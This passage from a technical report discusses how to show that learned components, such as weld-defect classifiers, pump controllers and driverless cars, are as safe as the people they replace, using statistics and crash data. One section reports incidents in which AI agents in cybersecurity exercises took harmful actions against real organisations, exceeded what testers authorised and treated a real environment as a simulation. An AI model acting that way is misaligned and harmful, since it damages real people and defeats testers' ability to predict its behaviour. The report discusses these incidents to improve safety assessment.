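Weighting does not settle every case. If a missed large defect caused a leak only one time in 100, the component's misses would cause 0.038 leaks, slightly fewer than the radiographers' misses. But the component would still sometimes miss a defect that any competent person would have seen. It should therefore replace the radiographers if the standard is total harm, but not if the standard forbids errors a careful person would not make.

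Regulation 157 is closer to the stricter view, since it distinguishes collisions that are reasonably foreseeable and preventable from the rest. A practical argument for making the same distinction with welds is that an obvious miss suggests the component does not work the way its developers think, which makes their estimate of how often such misses will recur less trustworthy. But if the estimate is sound, refusing the component means accepting more leaks overall to avoid the ones caused by obvious misses. A simple separate check for large defects might make this choice unnecessary.

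### Less harm in total, but more for some people

In a hypothetical town, 100 car occupants and 50 pedestrians and cyclists are injured on the roads each year. After automated cars arrive, the figures are 50 and 70. Total injuries fall by 20 per cent, from 150 to 120, so the cars pass the "at least as good overall" rule and have a positive risk balance. But injuries to pedestrians and cyclists, who may never use the cars, rise by 40 per cent.

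The draft British principles address this by directing manufacturers to avoid "any disproportionate increase in risk to any group of road users". They do not specify how large an increase is disproportionate, or whether a larger benefit to others could justify it. Many who responded to the Law Commissions wanted a firmer rule under which no group faces more risk than it does now. The issue is significant in cities. Transport for London told the Commissions that 3,147 pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists died or were seriously injured in London in 2019, compared with 575 car occupants.

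Designers have some control over who bears the risk. *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* (2026) compares a vehicle that plans its path based only on the risk to itself with one that also accounts for the risk to others. The second vehicle greatly reduced the risk to everyone else by accepting a small increase in its own. If a manufacturer's cars injure more pedestrians, the regulator can therefore ask whether a different setting would have prevented the extra injuries.

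Weld inspection can shift harm too. If a component catches more defects but raises many false alarms, people near the plant are better protected from leaks, but maintenance workers receive more radiation from unnecessary repairs. A dutyholder that reports only the total risk would hide this from the workers who bear the extra risk. The dutyholder should state the risk to each group before and after the substitution, even if it then argues that the change is worthwhile.

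### A present process with no recorded errors

ONR reports that the existing process for sorting nuclear waste has sent no items to the wrong place. The visual component described earlier would partly replace that process. Being "as good as the existing process" would then seem to mean making no errors, and no test can show that a component will never make one.

If people have handled 3,000 items with no recorded errors, their true error rate could still be as high as about one in 1,000. If the dutyholder allows the component that rate but people actually make one error in 100,000 items, the component could be 100 times worse and still count as equal. A clean record also means little if errors could go unnoticed, as when an item is misplaced and nobody looks at it again.

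The dutyholder can create errors to count by mixing difficult dummy items with known contents into the waste and comparing how many the workers and the component get wrong. If the workers miss 4 out of 200, that is the rate the component has to match. The result depends on which dummies the testers choose, and workers who know about the trial may take more care than usual, so the trial gives a comparison on difficult items rather than an error rate for ordinary work.

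The dutyholder could also drop the claim of equivalence and use a fixed risk target, based on the harm a misplaced item would do and the chance that a later check would find it. This is often the more honest choice. The dutyholder would then claim that the risk is tolerable, not that it is no higher than before.

### Whether matching people is enough

Many who responded to the Law Commissions thought even the careful and competent driver was too low a standard. Transport for London, which aims to eliminate deaths and serious injuries from its network by 2041, wanted vehicles to be safer than such a driver and to keep improving. The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a campaign group, wants regulators to require better safety than recent accident data show for the same area and type of service, because automation should help the EU reach its road safety goals.

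One argument for requiring machines to be safer than humans is that automated vehicles do not get drunk, tired or bored. If such a vehicle still crashes as often as a careful human, it must be failing in other ways, and its designers may be able to remove many of those failures. The ALARP principle, which requires risk to be as low as reasonably practicable, also supports a higher standard, because matching the staff's safety does not justify rejecting a better component available at modest cost.

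The opposing argument is that a higher standard would lead to more deaths by delaying the technology. The Law Commissions cite work by the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, in support of allowing vehicles onto the road when they are only slightly safer than people. These vehicles would save some lives at once and more as the technology improves. The UK government gives delay as a reason for not going beyond "equivalent". It adds that nobody has defined a higher standard, and that many of the behaviours people suggested for one matched those they had listed for a careful and competent driver.

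Whether delay leads to more deaths overall depends on what makes the vehicles improve. Suppose 200 people a year die in the kind of driving that automated vehicles could take over. Vehicles 10 per cent safer than people are ready now and would save 20 lives a year. Vehicles 75 per cent safer will be ready in five years and would save 150 lives a year. If the better vehicles will arrive in five years whatever regulators do, refusing the first ones leads to 5 × 20 = 100 more deaths.

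But manufacturers might improve their vehicles only because the standard forces them to. If they would otherwise stop at 10 per cent, the strict standard saves fewer lives for the first five years, catches up about nine months later and then saves 130 more lives every year. An early crash could also put people off, and the insurer Direct Line warned that allowing more accidents could have long-term effects on take-up.

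A regulator can raise the standard over time. Bryan Reimer, a researcher at MIT, suggested starting with vehicles that are 5 per cent safer than human drivers and requiring another 5 per cent every other year. This would allow early use while keeping pressure on developers to improve, provided the regulator can measure differences that small.

The argument from delay is weaker for weld inspection, because the plant can already use the component as a second reader. While the dutyholder waits for a better component, it mainly loses the saving in radiographers' time.

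### The margin that the public expects

Surveys suggest that many people want automated vehicles to be safer than human drivers. *Community Driving-Safety Deterioration as a Push Factor for Public Endorsement* (2026) summarises earlier research, including a 2019 study by Nees in which most respondents rated their own driving as above average. These people may not think a vehicle that is "safer than the average driver" is safer than they are. The paper also cites an experiment published in 2020, which found that people would accept automated drivers only if they were substantially safer than human ones.

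Drivers who rate themselves above average may be overconfident, but they could still be right. Crashes are probably spread unevenly among drivers, as misses were among the five radiographers, so most drivers can have a crash rate below the average. Those drivers would increase their risk by switching to a vehicle of average safety.

British research suggests that public support for a safety standard depends partly on how it is explained. In six workshops that the UK government commissioned, participants gave moderate support to the "careful and competent" driver standard, and more when it was clear that such a driver is better than average. They also found the phrase ambiguous. A separate survey by the consultancy DG Cities found that a higher standard could significantly increase public support, although safety was not a priority for many respondents.

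Estimates of the margin vary widely. The research group Driverless Futures? told the Law Commissions that, in some early studies, a sizeable share of the public wanted self-driving cars to be at least 100 times safer than conventional ones, which is closer to what people expect of trains and aircraft. That would mean at least 99 per cent fewer casualties. The Institute of Highway Engineers proposed a cut of at least 75 per cent, which would make the vehicles at least four times as safe. Survey answers about an unfamiliar technology are weak evidence of what people will accept once they have used it, so neither figure is a sound basis for a safety target. Still, the figures suggest that a company could satisfy the regulator by proving its vehicle as safe as a careful driver, without persuading many of the people who share the road with it.

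## How much testing can show

Once a dutyholder has chosen a standard, such as missing no more than 10 per cent of serious defects, it has to show that the component meets that standard. The most direct evidence comes from testing the component on many demands and counting its failures. But a component that passes every test can still fail in service, so the dutyholder has to work out how low a failure probability the results support.

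### Tests without a failure

If a component fails on each demand with probability p, and its failures are independent, the probability that it completes n demands in a row without failing is (1 − p)ⁿ. A component that fails one time in ten has a 0.9¹⁰ = 35 per cent chance of completing ten demands without failing, so ten successes are weak evidence that a component fails less often than that. Its chance of completing 29 is only 0.9²⁹ = 4.7 per cent. Testers who see 29 demands without a failure can therefore claim, with 95 per cent confidence, that the failure probability is below 0.1.

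In general, the number of failure-free demands has to satisfy

(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, or n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p).

When p is small, this is close to 3/p, so a claim that is ten times stricter needs ten times as many demands.

| Claimed failure probability | Failure-free demands needed | Time at ten minutes per demand |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 29 | 5 hours |
| 0.01 | 299 | 2 days |
| 0.001 | 2,995 | 3 weeks |
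| 0.0001 | 29,956 | 7 months |

The rule holds only if the component stays the same throughout, the test results are independent of one another, and the test demands resemble those in service and occur in the same proportions.

The 95 per cent confidence level is a property of the test procedure rather than of the component that passes. Suppose that every version the developers produce misses exactly 10 per cent of defects. Each version then has a 4.7 per cent chance of passing a test that requires it to detect all of 29 new defects. If the developers retrain and retest after each failure, there is a 38 per cent chance that at least one of the first ten versions passes, although none is better than the rest. A safety case should therefore report the failed tests as well as the successful one.

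### Allowing a few misses

To show that the component meets the weld proposal's target of 90 per cent detection with 95 per cent confidence, a test must include 29 defects if the component may miss none. A good component will often fail such a test, since one that detects 95 per cent of defects has only a 0.95²⁹ = 23 per cent chance of finding all 29.

A larger test can allow for some misses. With 46 defects and one miss allowed, a component that detects exactly 90 per cent passes with probability

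0.9⁴⁶ + (46 × 0.1 × 0.9⁴⁵) = 0.048,

which is still below 0.05. With two misses allowed, the test needs 61 defects. All three tests support the same claim, but the larger ones are fairer to a good component.

| Defects in the test | Misses allowed | Chance of passing if it detects 95% | Chance of passing if it detects 98% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29 | 0 | 23% | 56% |
| 46 | 1 | 32% | 77% |
| 61 | 2 | 41% | 88% |

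The testers have to choose the size of the test before they start. If they begin with 29 defects, extend the test to a total of 46 after one miss and to 61 after a second, a component that detects only 90 per cent of defects has about a 9 per cent chance of passing, instead of the intended 5 per cent.

### Showing that a component is no worse than people

When the target is human performance, the dutyholder usually has to measure both the component's miss rate and the human miss rate, and chance affects both measurements. No finite test can show that the two rates are identical, so a non-inferiority test checks whether the component could be worse than people by more than a stated margin. The testers subtract the measured human rate from the component's and calculate an upper confidence limit for the difference. The component passes if this limit is below the margin.

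Suppose that radiographers and a component read the same 600 defective welds, with a margin of 2 percentage points. Both miss 18 of the defects, the radiographers alone miss another 12, and the component alone misses another 15. The radiographers' miss rate is 30/600 = 5 per cent, and the component's is 33/600 = 5.5 per cent. The difference is 0.005, and its standard error, which measures the uncertainty due to chance, depends only on the defects that one side found and the other missed:

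√(12 + 15 − (15 − 12)²/600) / 600 = 0.0087.

The upper limit at 95 per cent confidence is 0.005 + (1.645 × 0.0087) = 0.019. This is just below 0.02, so the component passes.

If the radiographers and the component had each read a different set of 600 defects, with the same miss rates, the standard error would have been 0.0129 and the upper limit 0.026. The component would have failed, even though the testers would have had to find twice as many defective welds. With separate sets, one side might have received harder defects. When both read the same welds, the 18 defects that neither found count equally against both and don't affect the difference between their miss rates.

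Choosing the margin requires a judgement about safety, which statistics cannot supply. With a margin of 2 percentage points, a component could miss 7 per cent of defects where radiographers miss 5 per cent, which is 40 per cent more missed defects. The dutyholder could derive the margin from its leak calculations, and should fix it before anyone sees the results. It also needs to compare each new version of the component with the original radiographers. If each version were allowed to be 2 points worse than the last, three upgrades could raise the miss rate from 5 to 11 per cent without any version failing its test.

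Easy cases can also distort the result. If the testers add 600 defects so obvious that neither the component nor a human operator misses any, the difference and its standard error both halve, and the upper limit falls to about 0.01. The component now passes comfortably, although its performance on the difficult defects has not changed.

### Adding what the assessor already knows

The failure-free rule is the same for every component, whatever else is known about it. Bayesian methods use earlier evidence to assign a probability to each possible failure rate (the prior), then update these probabilities with the test results. The prior can be difficult to choose because an assessor may have good reason to think that a component is probably reliable, but no basis for assigning a probability to every failure rate between 0 and 1.

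Conservative Bayesian inference requires only the beliefs the assessor can justify. In a basic version that Salako and Zhao (2022) review in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, the assessor states a prior confidence c that the failure probability is no higher than an ambitious engineering goal g. The safety case needs it to be no higher than a looser bound b. Many different priors fit this one belief, and the method uses the most pessimistic of them. The worst case puts probability c exactly at g, and the rest just above b, where a component is bad enough to breach the requirement but has the best chance of passing the test anyway. After n successes, the assessor's confidence that the component meets the bound is at least

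c(1 − g)ⁿ / [c(1 − g)ⁿ + (1 − c)(1 − b)ⁿ].

Suppose that b is 0.01 and g is 0.001, and that a component gets through 299 demands without failing.

| Prior confidence in the goal | Confidence in the bound after 299 successes | Successes needed for 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 62% | 569 |
| 50% | 94% | 326 |
| 90% | 99% | 83 |

Strong prior evidence can cut the required testing by almost three-quarters compared with the failure-free rule, but weak prior evidence nearly doubles it. For conventional software, this evidence often comes from the quality of the development process and from analysis of the code. Both sources are weaker for a learned component, so the top row will often apply. Assessors could justify more confidence if the same fixed model had already worked well at a similar plant.

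Cautious assumptions add more to the amount of testing required when the reliability claim is strict. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) considers software that should have about a 99 per cent chance of handling its next 46 demands, which corresponds to a failure probability of roughly one in 4,600. With a uniform prior, which treats all failure probabilities as equally plausible, the claim requires 4,602 successes. If the analysis keeps only the total probability that this prior gives to each of three ranges, and assumes the worst about how it is spread within them, the claim requires between about 39,000 and 47,000 successes.

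A single failure raises the total number of demands required from 4,602 to 9,229 with the uniform prior, and to between about 52,000 and 63,000 with the conservative priors. If the assessor's prior beliefs are too vague, no number of later successes can make up for even one failure.

Salako and Muhammad cite work from 1997 showing that, when software fails during a test and the fault is fixed, it is more cautious to count the failure and assume that the fix made no difference than to start the test again. If the software fails on its 1,000th demand, starting again takes 4,602 more demands, while counting the failure takes 8,229. Even counting the failure may not be cautious enough for a learned component, because retraining produces a different model that needs a full new test. The failure is also a reason to have less prior confidence in the retrained model.

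### Weighting results by how often inputs occur

A test set rarely contains inputs in the proportions found in service, and developers often deliberately include extra examples of rare conditions. To correct for this, an assessor needs the operational profile, which gives the probability of each kind of input in service. Zhao and colleagues define a classifier's failure probability as the total probability of the inputs it gets wrong, so errors on common inputs count for more than errors on rare ones.

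Suppose that testers try a component on 100 defects in thin pipes, 100 in medium pipes and 100 in thick pipes, and it misses 1, 4 and 20 of them. The plain miss rate is 25/300, or 8.3 per cent. If 80 per cent of a plant's defects are in thin pipes, 15 per cent in medium and 5 per cent in thick, its expected miss rate there is

(0.80 × 0.01) + (0.15 × 0.04) + (0.05 × 0.20) = 0.024.

At a plant where the shares are 40, 10 and 50 per cent, the same component would miss 10.8 per cent. A miss rate measured at another plant or on the supplier's test set can therefore be wrong by a factor of four, even if the testers counted every miss correctly.

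Zhao and colleagues' model also uses evidence about robustness, meaning whether the component keeps giving the same answer when an image changes slightly. Robustness alone doesn't show that the answers are correct, since a classifier that answers "dog" to every picture is perfectly robust. The model therefore divides the possible inputs into small cells, estimates the share of each cell that the component gets wrong, and weights the cells by the operational profile. Testers can't label so many inputs by hand, but they can assume that every image in a small enough cell has the same correct label as the known image at its centre. This assumption is based on earlier research, which found that pictures of different things in the image collections examined were always some minimum distance apart, several times larger than the changes used in robustness tests.

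*Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, a later version of this work by Dong, Huang and colleagues, applies the model to simulated underwater vehicles and real ground vehicles, and proposes using the model's results as prior evidence for a Bayesian assessment of the whole vehicle. The assumption about distance may be harder to defend for weld films. A hairline crack can differ from a scratch by a few pixels, so two nearly identical films might need different labels. Developers would have to check the assumption on real films before they used the method.

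Burton (2022), in *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning*, argues that nobody can fully describe the distribution of inputs for a complex task such as driving, so a measured failure rate only approximates the real one. A lower target failure rate requires a more exact estimate. Burton concludes that black-box tests typically won't be enough, and wants assessors to combine them with evidence about the model's particular weaknesses and about the safeguards that catch its errors in operation.

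### Can testing support an operator's claim?

NCC Group judges that learned components cannot yet match conventional software because of difficulties that it calls "effectively insurmountable" for all but the simplest applications. It also doubts that testing can demonstrate the reliability typically required of any safety-related system.

A dutyholder can reply that the failure probabilities claimed for operators are often between 0.1 and 0.01, a much less demanding standard than engineers expect of conventional protection software. To replace the pump operator, whose assumed failure probability is 0.05, developers need 59 successful tests in a row rather than 30,000.

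This reply holds even though, as NCC Group points out, tests cover only a tiny fraction of the possible inputs. Poor coverage is a serious problem when engineers choose test cases by hand and infer the rest, but it matters much less when the test demands are a random sample of those the component will meet in service. The accuracy of a random test depends on the number of demands in it, not on the number that could exist, just as an opinion poll needs about as many respondents in a large country as in a small one. If a component fails on 1 per cent of service inputs, it will fail on about 1 per cent of a random sample, however irregularly the failures are scattered among the inputs.

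The reply therefore depends on whether developers can obtain such a sample and score it correctly.

#### Rare emergencies

The plant's main pump stops once in ten years, so collecting 59 real demands would take 590 years at one plant and about 12 years at 50 plants. Deep weld cracks are also scarce, and at two per round of inspection, collecting 29 would take 15 rounds. False alarms are much easier to measure, because every round includes almost 2,000 sound welds.

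To test for missed detections, developers have to create the demands themselves, by planting defects in sample welds or simulating pump faults. NCC Group warns that even detailed simulations leave things out, and that nobody can predict how a learned model will respond to small differences. Analysts use simulators to test human operators too, but if the simulator omits a vibration that the component has learned to rely on, an experienced operator can probably ignore its absence. NCC Group gives the example of software that should detect anomalies in medical images but instead learns to recognise the name of the hospital that supplied most of the positive images. A component could similarly learn to recognise simulated faults by features that only the simulator produces.

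Developers can check a simulator against common events. If the plant stops its pump four times a year for maintenance, they can simulate the same stops and see whether the component gives the same output for the real and simulated data. A good match would support using the simulator to model real faults, though it would not prove that the simulator is right about conditions that have never occurred at the plant.

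An overall failure probability can hide failures in the worst emergencies. Suppose that a site-wide power cut causes 1 per cent of pump stoppages, and that the component always fails in these cases. The component has a 5 per cent chance of passing a random test of 299 demands, because the sample may contain no power cuts. Its overall failure probability may be acceptable, but the plant may need the pump most during a power cut. The developers could set a separate target for power cuts. Supporting a claimed failure probability of 0.1 would take only 29 simulated power cuts, but testing ten such conditions, each with a target of 0.01, would take almost 3,000 demands.

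#### Inputs missing from the test

Developers commonly split one dataset into a training set and a test set. According to NCC Group, a good result on the test set shows that the model fits the data, but not that it will work in service. If all the films came from one scanner, neither set includes films from any other scanner.

Simple arithmetic shows how much such a gap matters. Suppose that the test represents 95 per cent of the inputs in service, and that the developers have shown a failure probability below 0.01 on these. Nobody knows how the component performs on the other 5 per cent. If it fails on all of them, its overall failure probability could be as high as

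(0.95 × 0.01) + (0.05 × 1) = 0.0595.

Even in this worst case, a claim of 0.1 still holds. A claim of 0.05 does not, and the developers could not support a claim of 0.01 however many more tests they ran on familiar inputs. The reply to NCC Group is therefore much stronger for a claim of 0.1 than for one of 0.01.

The dutyholder can use the failure-free rule to estimate the share of the plant's films that the test set does not represent. If someone checks 299 randomly chosen films from the plant and finds that the test set represents all of them, the dutyholder can be 95 per cent confident that that share is below 1 per cent. This works only if the checker can recognise a film that is unusual in a way that matters to the component.

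*Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning* (Burton and Herd, 2023) uses a distinction from 1921 between decisions under risk, where people know the probabilities, and decisions under uncertainty, where they do not. A test result can support a decision under risk. Decisions about inputs that nobody has thought of are made under uncertainty, and the dutyholder can only reduce the share of such inputs by limiting where the component operates. The component's confidence score is not a dependable warning. NCC Group finds little evidence that such scores match the probability of being right, and advises against relying on them in operation.

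#### Tests that repeat each other

Suppose that developers have 300 images of defects, but that these are ten images of each of 30 welds. If the component always gets all ten images of a weld right or all ten wrong, the test contains only 30 independent demands, and supports a claim of 0.1 instead of 0.01. If the ten results are only partly related, with a correlation of 0.5, the images are worth about

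300 / (1 + 9 × 0.5) = 55

independent ones, which supports a claim of just over 0.05. Video is especially prone to this problem, because successive frames are almost identical.

Salako and Zhao describe several reasons why failures come in clusters. Conditions may stay difficult for a while, as when an aircraft flies through bad weather, or one failure may corrupt the software's internal state and cause the next. It is more reasonable to assume that failures are independent for equipment that rarely has to act and resets in between, such as the pump component.

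If the results may be related, a long run of successes could mean that the component is reliable or that the test stayed in easy conditions. Salako and Zhao show that in some circumstances a few isolated failures can leave the assessor more confident than none at all, presumably because the failures show that the results are not stuck in one state. They also find that an assessor who starts with too little confidence can become less confident as successes accumulate, which makes the testing futile. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) gives sceptical assessors a way to include their doubts about independence in the calculation and see whether they make a difference. Testers can avoid much of the problem by collecting images of more welds and fewer images of each.

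#### Wrong answers in the answer key

Testers can count misses only if they know the correct answers. For many learned components, a person has to label each test case, which NCC Group considers impractical on a large scale. Labeling 60 cases is manageable, which is another reason modest claims are easier to support, though the labels may still be wrong.

Suppose a set of films shows 100 real cracks, and the experts who label it overlook the five faintest. The component learned from the same experts and misses the same five, plus one of the others. The test shows one miss in 95, or about 1 per cent, but the true miss rate is 6 per cent. Testing on more films labelled by the same experts would make the estimate more precise, but it would still be wrong. Using planted defects or cutting the welds open avoids this problem.

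#### Where the reply succeeds

Given these difficulties, the reply holds for some tasks but not others. Weld inspection is a favourable case because developers can plant defects, find out the true condition of each weld, fix the type of scanner and reserve unusual films for the radiographer. A well-designed test could probably support a miss rate of a few per cent. For a control-room emergency that the plant has never had, the test demands come from a simulator that nobody can fully check, so even a failure probability of 0.1 may be hard to justify.

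The confidence a dutyholder needs also depends on what happens after a failure. NCC Group considers a component that spares an operator from radiation. If its failures are harmless and recovering from them is no more dangerous than the original task, its use may be justifiable under ALARP. If a failure, or the work to recover from it, would be far more dangerous than the original task, NCC Group expects the necessary confidence to be unachievable.

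### Agents that may behave differently in a test

The failure-free rule also assumes that a component behaves the same way in a test as in service. This is reasonable for a fixed weld classifier, which receives one film at a time, with little information about where the film came from. The assumption is much less reasonable for a general-purpose agent, an AI model that carries out long tasks by choosing its own steps, because its behaviour can depend on signs that its surroundings are artificial.

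In September 2026, the AI developer Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during cybersecurity exercises. The models were told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had connected them. In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software library. In its written reasoning, the model repeatedly described the environment as simulated, despite clear evidence that it was real. When researchers replayed parts of the incident with stronger signs that the environment was real, the model mostly carried on, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous.

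Anthropic's tests before release gave no warning of misbehaviour this severe. None had combined mixed signals about whether the environment was real with a task that had no permitted solution. This gap in the test inputs is like those described above but harder to find, because the situations an agent can face vary far more than weld films can.

Anthropic then built simulated versions of the exercise. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82 per cent of runs, compared with 31 per cent for Claude Opus 5 and 33 per cent for Claude Mythos 5.1, both newer models. A safety case could not use any of these figures as a failure probability, because the simulation software was designed to provoke harmful behaviour and Anthropic does not know how often such situations arise in service. The newer models also acted harmfully only when their reasoning described the environment as fake,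 which it was. They might behave better in a real environment, or they might wrongly conclude that it was fake, as Mythos 5 did.

A separate incident raised similar doubts. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 went beyond what testers had authorised in 9 of 43 runs at the AI Security Institute, a British government research body, and affected real people and organisations. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026), by the institute's own researchers Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, found that the model often attacked even in situations where, if asked directly, it answered that an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in other companies' models, and they advise testers to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning describes the situation as a simulation.

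These were offensive exercises with the usual safeguards switched off, and Anthropic thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use. They show that good results in one set of tests can fail to predict behaviour in another setting, though not that an agent would be dangerous in a control room. Anthropic says that designing tests that represent how a model will behave in service is an open research problem.

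A dutyholder can come close to a representative test of a weld classifier by running it on real films for a year and recording its answers without acting on them. This is harder with an agent, because each action changes what the agent sees next. If nobody carries out its first proposal, the test cannot show what it would have done afterwards. Anthropic had a similar difficulty when it gave newer models the records of the incidents and asked for a single next step. It warns that the results may not reliably indicate what those models would do over a whole task.

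## Comparisons with people in driving and medicine

Developers of a pump component might wait 12 years for 59 real demands, even with 50 plants. A taxi fleet meets real traffic every day, so driving has produced far more evidence about replacing people than most substitutions will. Medicine has less data than driving but, unlike driving, has a large randomized trial of the new arrangement.

### Waymo's crash record

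Waymo runs taxis with nobody in the driver's seat in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. According to Waymo, they had driven 271.3 million miles without a driver by the end of June 2026. The company compares the number of crashes they have had, regardless of fault, with the number human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas.

| Crashes involving | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Reduction | Approximate 95% interval |
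|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85 to 99% |
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79 to 85% |
| An airbag in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77 to 85% |
| An injury in a pedestrian crash | 93 | 7 | 93% | 84 to 97% |
| An injury in a cyclist crash | 65 | 9 | 86% | 74 to 94% |
| An injury in a motorcycle crash | 43 | 8 | 82% | 63 to 92% |

The counts in the first three rows are calculated from the percentages and differences that Waymo publishes. The intervals account only for chance variation in the number of Waymo crashes and treat the human figure as exact. Chance has little effect on the human figure because people drive billions of miles in these areas. But if the human figure is a poor match for Waymo's driving, the true reduction could lie well outside the interval.

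The gains differ a lot between types of crash. At intersections, Waymo vehicles had 15 injury crashes where human drivers would have had 404. In front-to-rear crashes the figures were 88 and 169, and these crashes now make up nearly half of all Waymo's injury crashes. For head-on crashes that set off an airbag, the figures were 9 and 13, a difference too small to rule out chance.

This evidence covers a whole vehicle, including its sensors, its brakes and the remote staff who advise the software in confusing situations. It does not give a failure rate for any one learned component. For example, a safety case for a pedestrian detector could not use the 93 per cent as evidence that the detector misses fewer pedestrians than a driver does, because the vehicle may also drive more slowly or brake harder.

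### How Waymo matches the human benchmark

The human figures come from police crash records and official traffic estimates. Waymo includes only passenger vehicles in these figures and leaves out freeways, where its cars have driven few miles. It also starts with data from the counties where it operates, since a national average would mix city streets with empty rural roads.

Even within a county, some streets are more dangerous than others. Suppose human drivers have six injury crashes per million miles in a city centre and two in the suburbs, and do a quarter of their driving in the centre. Their average is (0.25 × 6) + (0.75 × 2) = 3 crashes per million miles. If a taxi fleet does 80 per cent of its driving in the centre, human drivers with the same mix of locations would average (0.8 × 6) + (0.2 × 2) = 5.2. Waymo makes this kind of adjustment over a grid of small areas.

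American crash researchers estimate that 32 per cent of injury crashes are not reported to police, whereas Waymo must report every alleged injury to the federal regulator. Waymo therefore multiplies the injury figure for human drivers by 1 / 0.68, or about 1.47. It makes no such correction for serious injuries or airbag deployments because it has no good estimate of how many go unreported, so those comparisons probably understate its advantage.

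Counting crashes instead of crashed vehicles would bias the result the other way. If two human drivers each travel 100 miles and then hit each other, they have had one crash in 200 miles. If a robotaxi travels 100 miles and then hits someone outside the fleet, the fleet has had one crash in 100 miles. The robotaxi looks twice as dangerous, although every driver in the example crashed once in 100 miles. Waymo avoids this by counting the vehicles in each human crash.

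Waymo's comparison with human drivers cannot adjust for time of day, because the traffic data are annual averages, and crash rates are higher late at night. Waymo also leaves out crashes in which nothing touched its vehicle, because police records would not list a human driver's car in such a crash either. If a robotaxi stopped abruptly and made two other cars collide, the crash would not be counted. The same exclusion applies to human drivers, but if robotaxis cause more such crashes than people do, the comparison would not show it.

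### What independent researchers found

*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) is a study from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body funded by insurers. The researchers read descriptions of automated vehicles' crashes and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police, rather than estimating how many human crashes go unreported. Of 736 incidents between July 2021 and December 2024, they judged that 80 would have been reported and 79 might have been, and they counted both groups.

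Waymo's driverless cars had 64 of these crashes in about 50 million miles, or 1.28 per million miles, while human drivers in the same areas had 4.06. Waymo's rate was therefore 68 per cent lower (ratio 0.32, 95 per cent interval 0.25 to 0.40). For injury crashes the reduction was 81 per cent, very close to Waymo's own figure.

Teoh and colleagues' judgement about which incidents were reportable to the police can be roughly checked. Federal records show police involvement in 16 per cent of the incidents they judged unreportable, 42 per cent of the doubtful ones and 68 per cent of the reportable ones. They took this as a sign that they had counted generously. But the percentages imply about 180 incidents with police involvement, more than the 159 they counted. If the shortfall is the same for Waymo's driverless cars, the 68 per cent reduction becomes about 64 per cent, so the choice of threshold,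 though subjective, makes little difference to the result.

#### The San Francisco benchmark

The two analyses differ widely on Austin and San Francisco. In Austin, Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo's crash rate was 3 per cent higher than human drivers', but this figure is based on only two Waymo crashes. Waymo reports 84 per cent fewer injury crashes there. San Francisco matters more to the overall result, because Waymo has driven about four times as far in the Bay Area as in Austin. Teoh and colleagues found only 35 per cent fewer crashes in San Francisco, while Waymo reports 90 per cent fewer injury crashes. Part of the gap arises because the analyses compare different outcomes, but their human benchmarks also differ.

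| Area | Human injury crashes per million miles (Teoh and colleagues) | The same, scaled up for unreported crashes | Waymo's benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 1.33 | 1.96 | 1.95 |
| Los Angeles | 1.73 | 2.54 | 2.49 |
| San Francisco | 1.27 | 1.87 | 6.71 |

Waymo's benchmark and the one from Teoh and colleagues agree almost exactly in Phoenix and Los Angeles once both allow for unreported crashes. In San Francisco, Waymo's is more than three times as high, probably because Teoh and colleagues used the whole urbanised area around the city, while Waymo gives the most weight to the dense streets where its taxis drive. Waymo's approach is better in principle because its cars drive on those streets, but nearly a third of its miles are in the Bay Area, and a large part of its headline result depends on this one adjustment.

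If the lower San Francisco figure were right, human drivers would have had about 625 injury crashes over Waymo's 271.3 million miles instead of 1,024, and Waymo's cars would have had 71 per cent fewer than human drivers. Without the correction for unreported crashes as well, Waymo's cars would still have had 57 per cent fewer. Both changes are probably too harsh on Waymo.

#### Which crashes are missing

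*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) avoids the mileage problem by measuring the share of crashes that fall into each type, so it can include companies that do not publish their mileage. Jang used a language model to sort 2,450 crash descriptions into the categories that the US government uses for human crashes, then compared the crashes from 2021 to 2024 with a national sample of police reports.

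Two kinds of crash made up a smaller share of crashes in driverless operation than in human driving. Crashes in which one vehicle turns across another's path had 0.23 to 0.46 times their human share, depending on which crashes counted as reportable, and single-vehicle crashes had 0.19 to 0.56 times theirs. The finding on single-vehicle crashes is firmer. The language model identified the crash type correctly only 74 per cent of the time, but its errors overcounted single-vehicle crashes, which would make the reduction look smaller. Its accuracy on turning crashes could not be measured from the records.

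Each rear-end crash has one striking vehicle and one struck vehicle, so the ratio of striking to being struck among human drivers is 1. Jang found that in the more serious rear-end crashes, driverless vehicles hit the car in front about once for every eight times another car hit them, a ratio of 0.12 (interval 0.05 to 0.23).

The mileage data do not support the worry that a low ratio reflects automated cars braking so abruptly that people run into them. Teoh and colleagues estimate that other cars rear-ended Waymo cars 40 per cent less often per mile than human-driven cars, although the interval for the rate ratio (0.35 to 1.03) just includes no difference.

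Both studies depend on reports that the companies write. Jang used a language model to determine from the company's description which vehicle hit the other. In 26 crashes, the recorded contact points showed that the automated vehicle hit the other one, but the model's output matched in only seven. Jang therefore relied on the contact points for the rear-end result. Teoh and colleagues used the descriptions to decide which vehicle struck the other, though their three human readers were presumably harder to mislead than the model.

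#### How far the result extends

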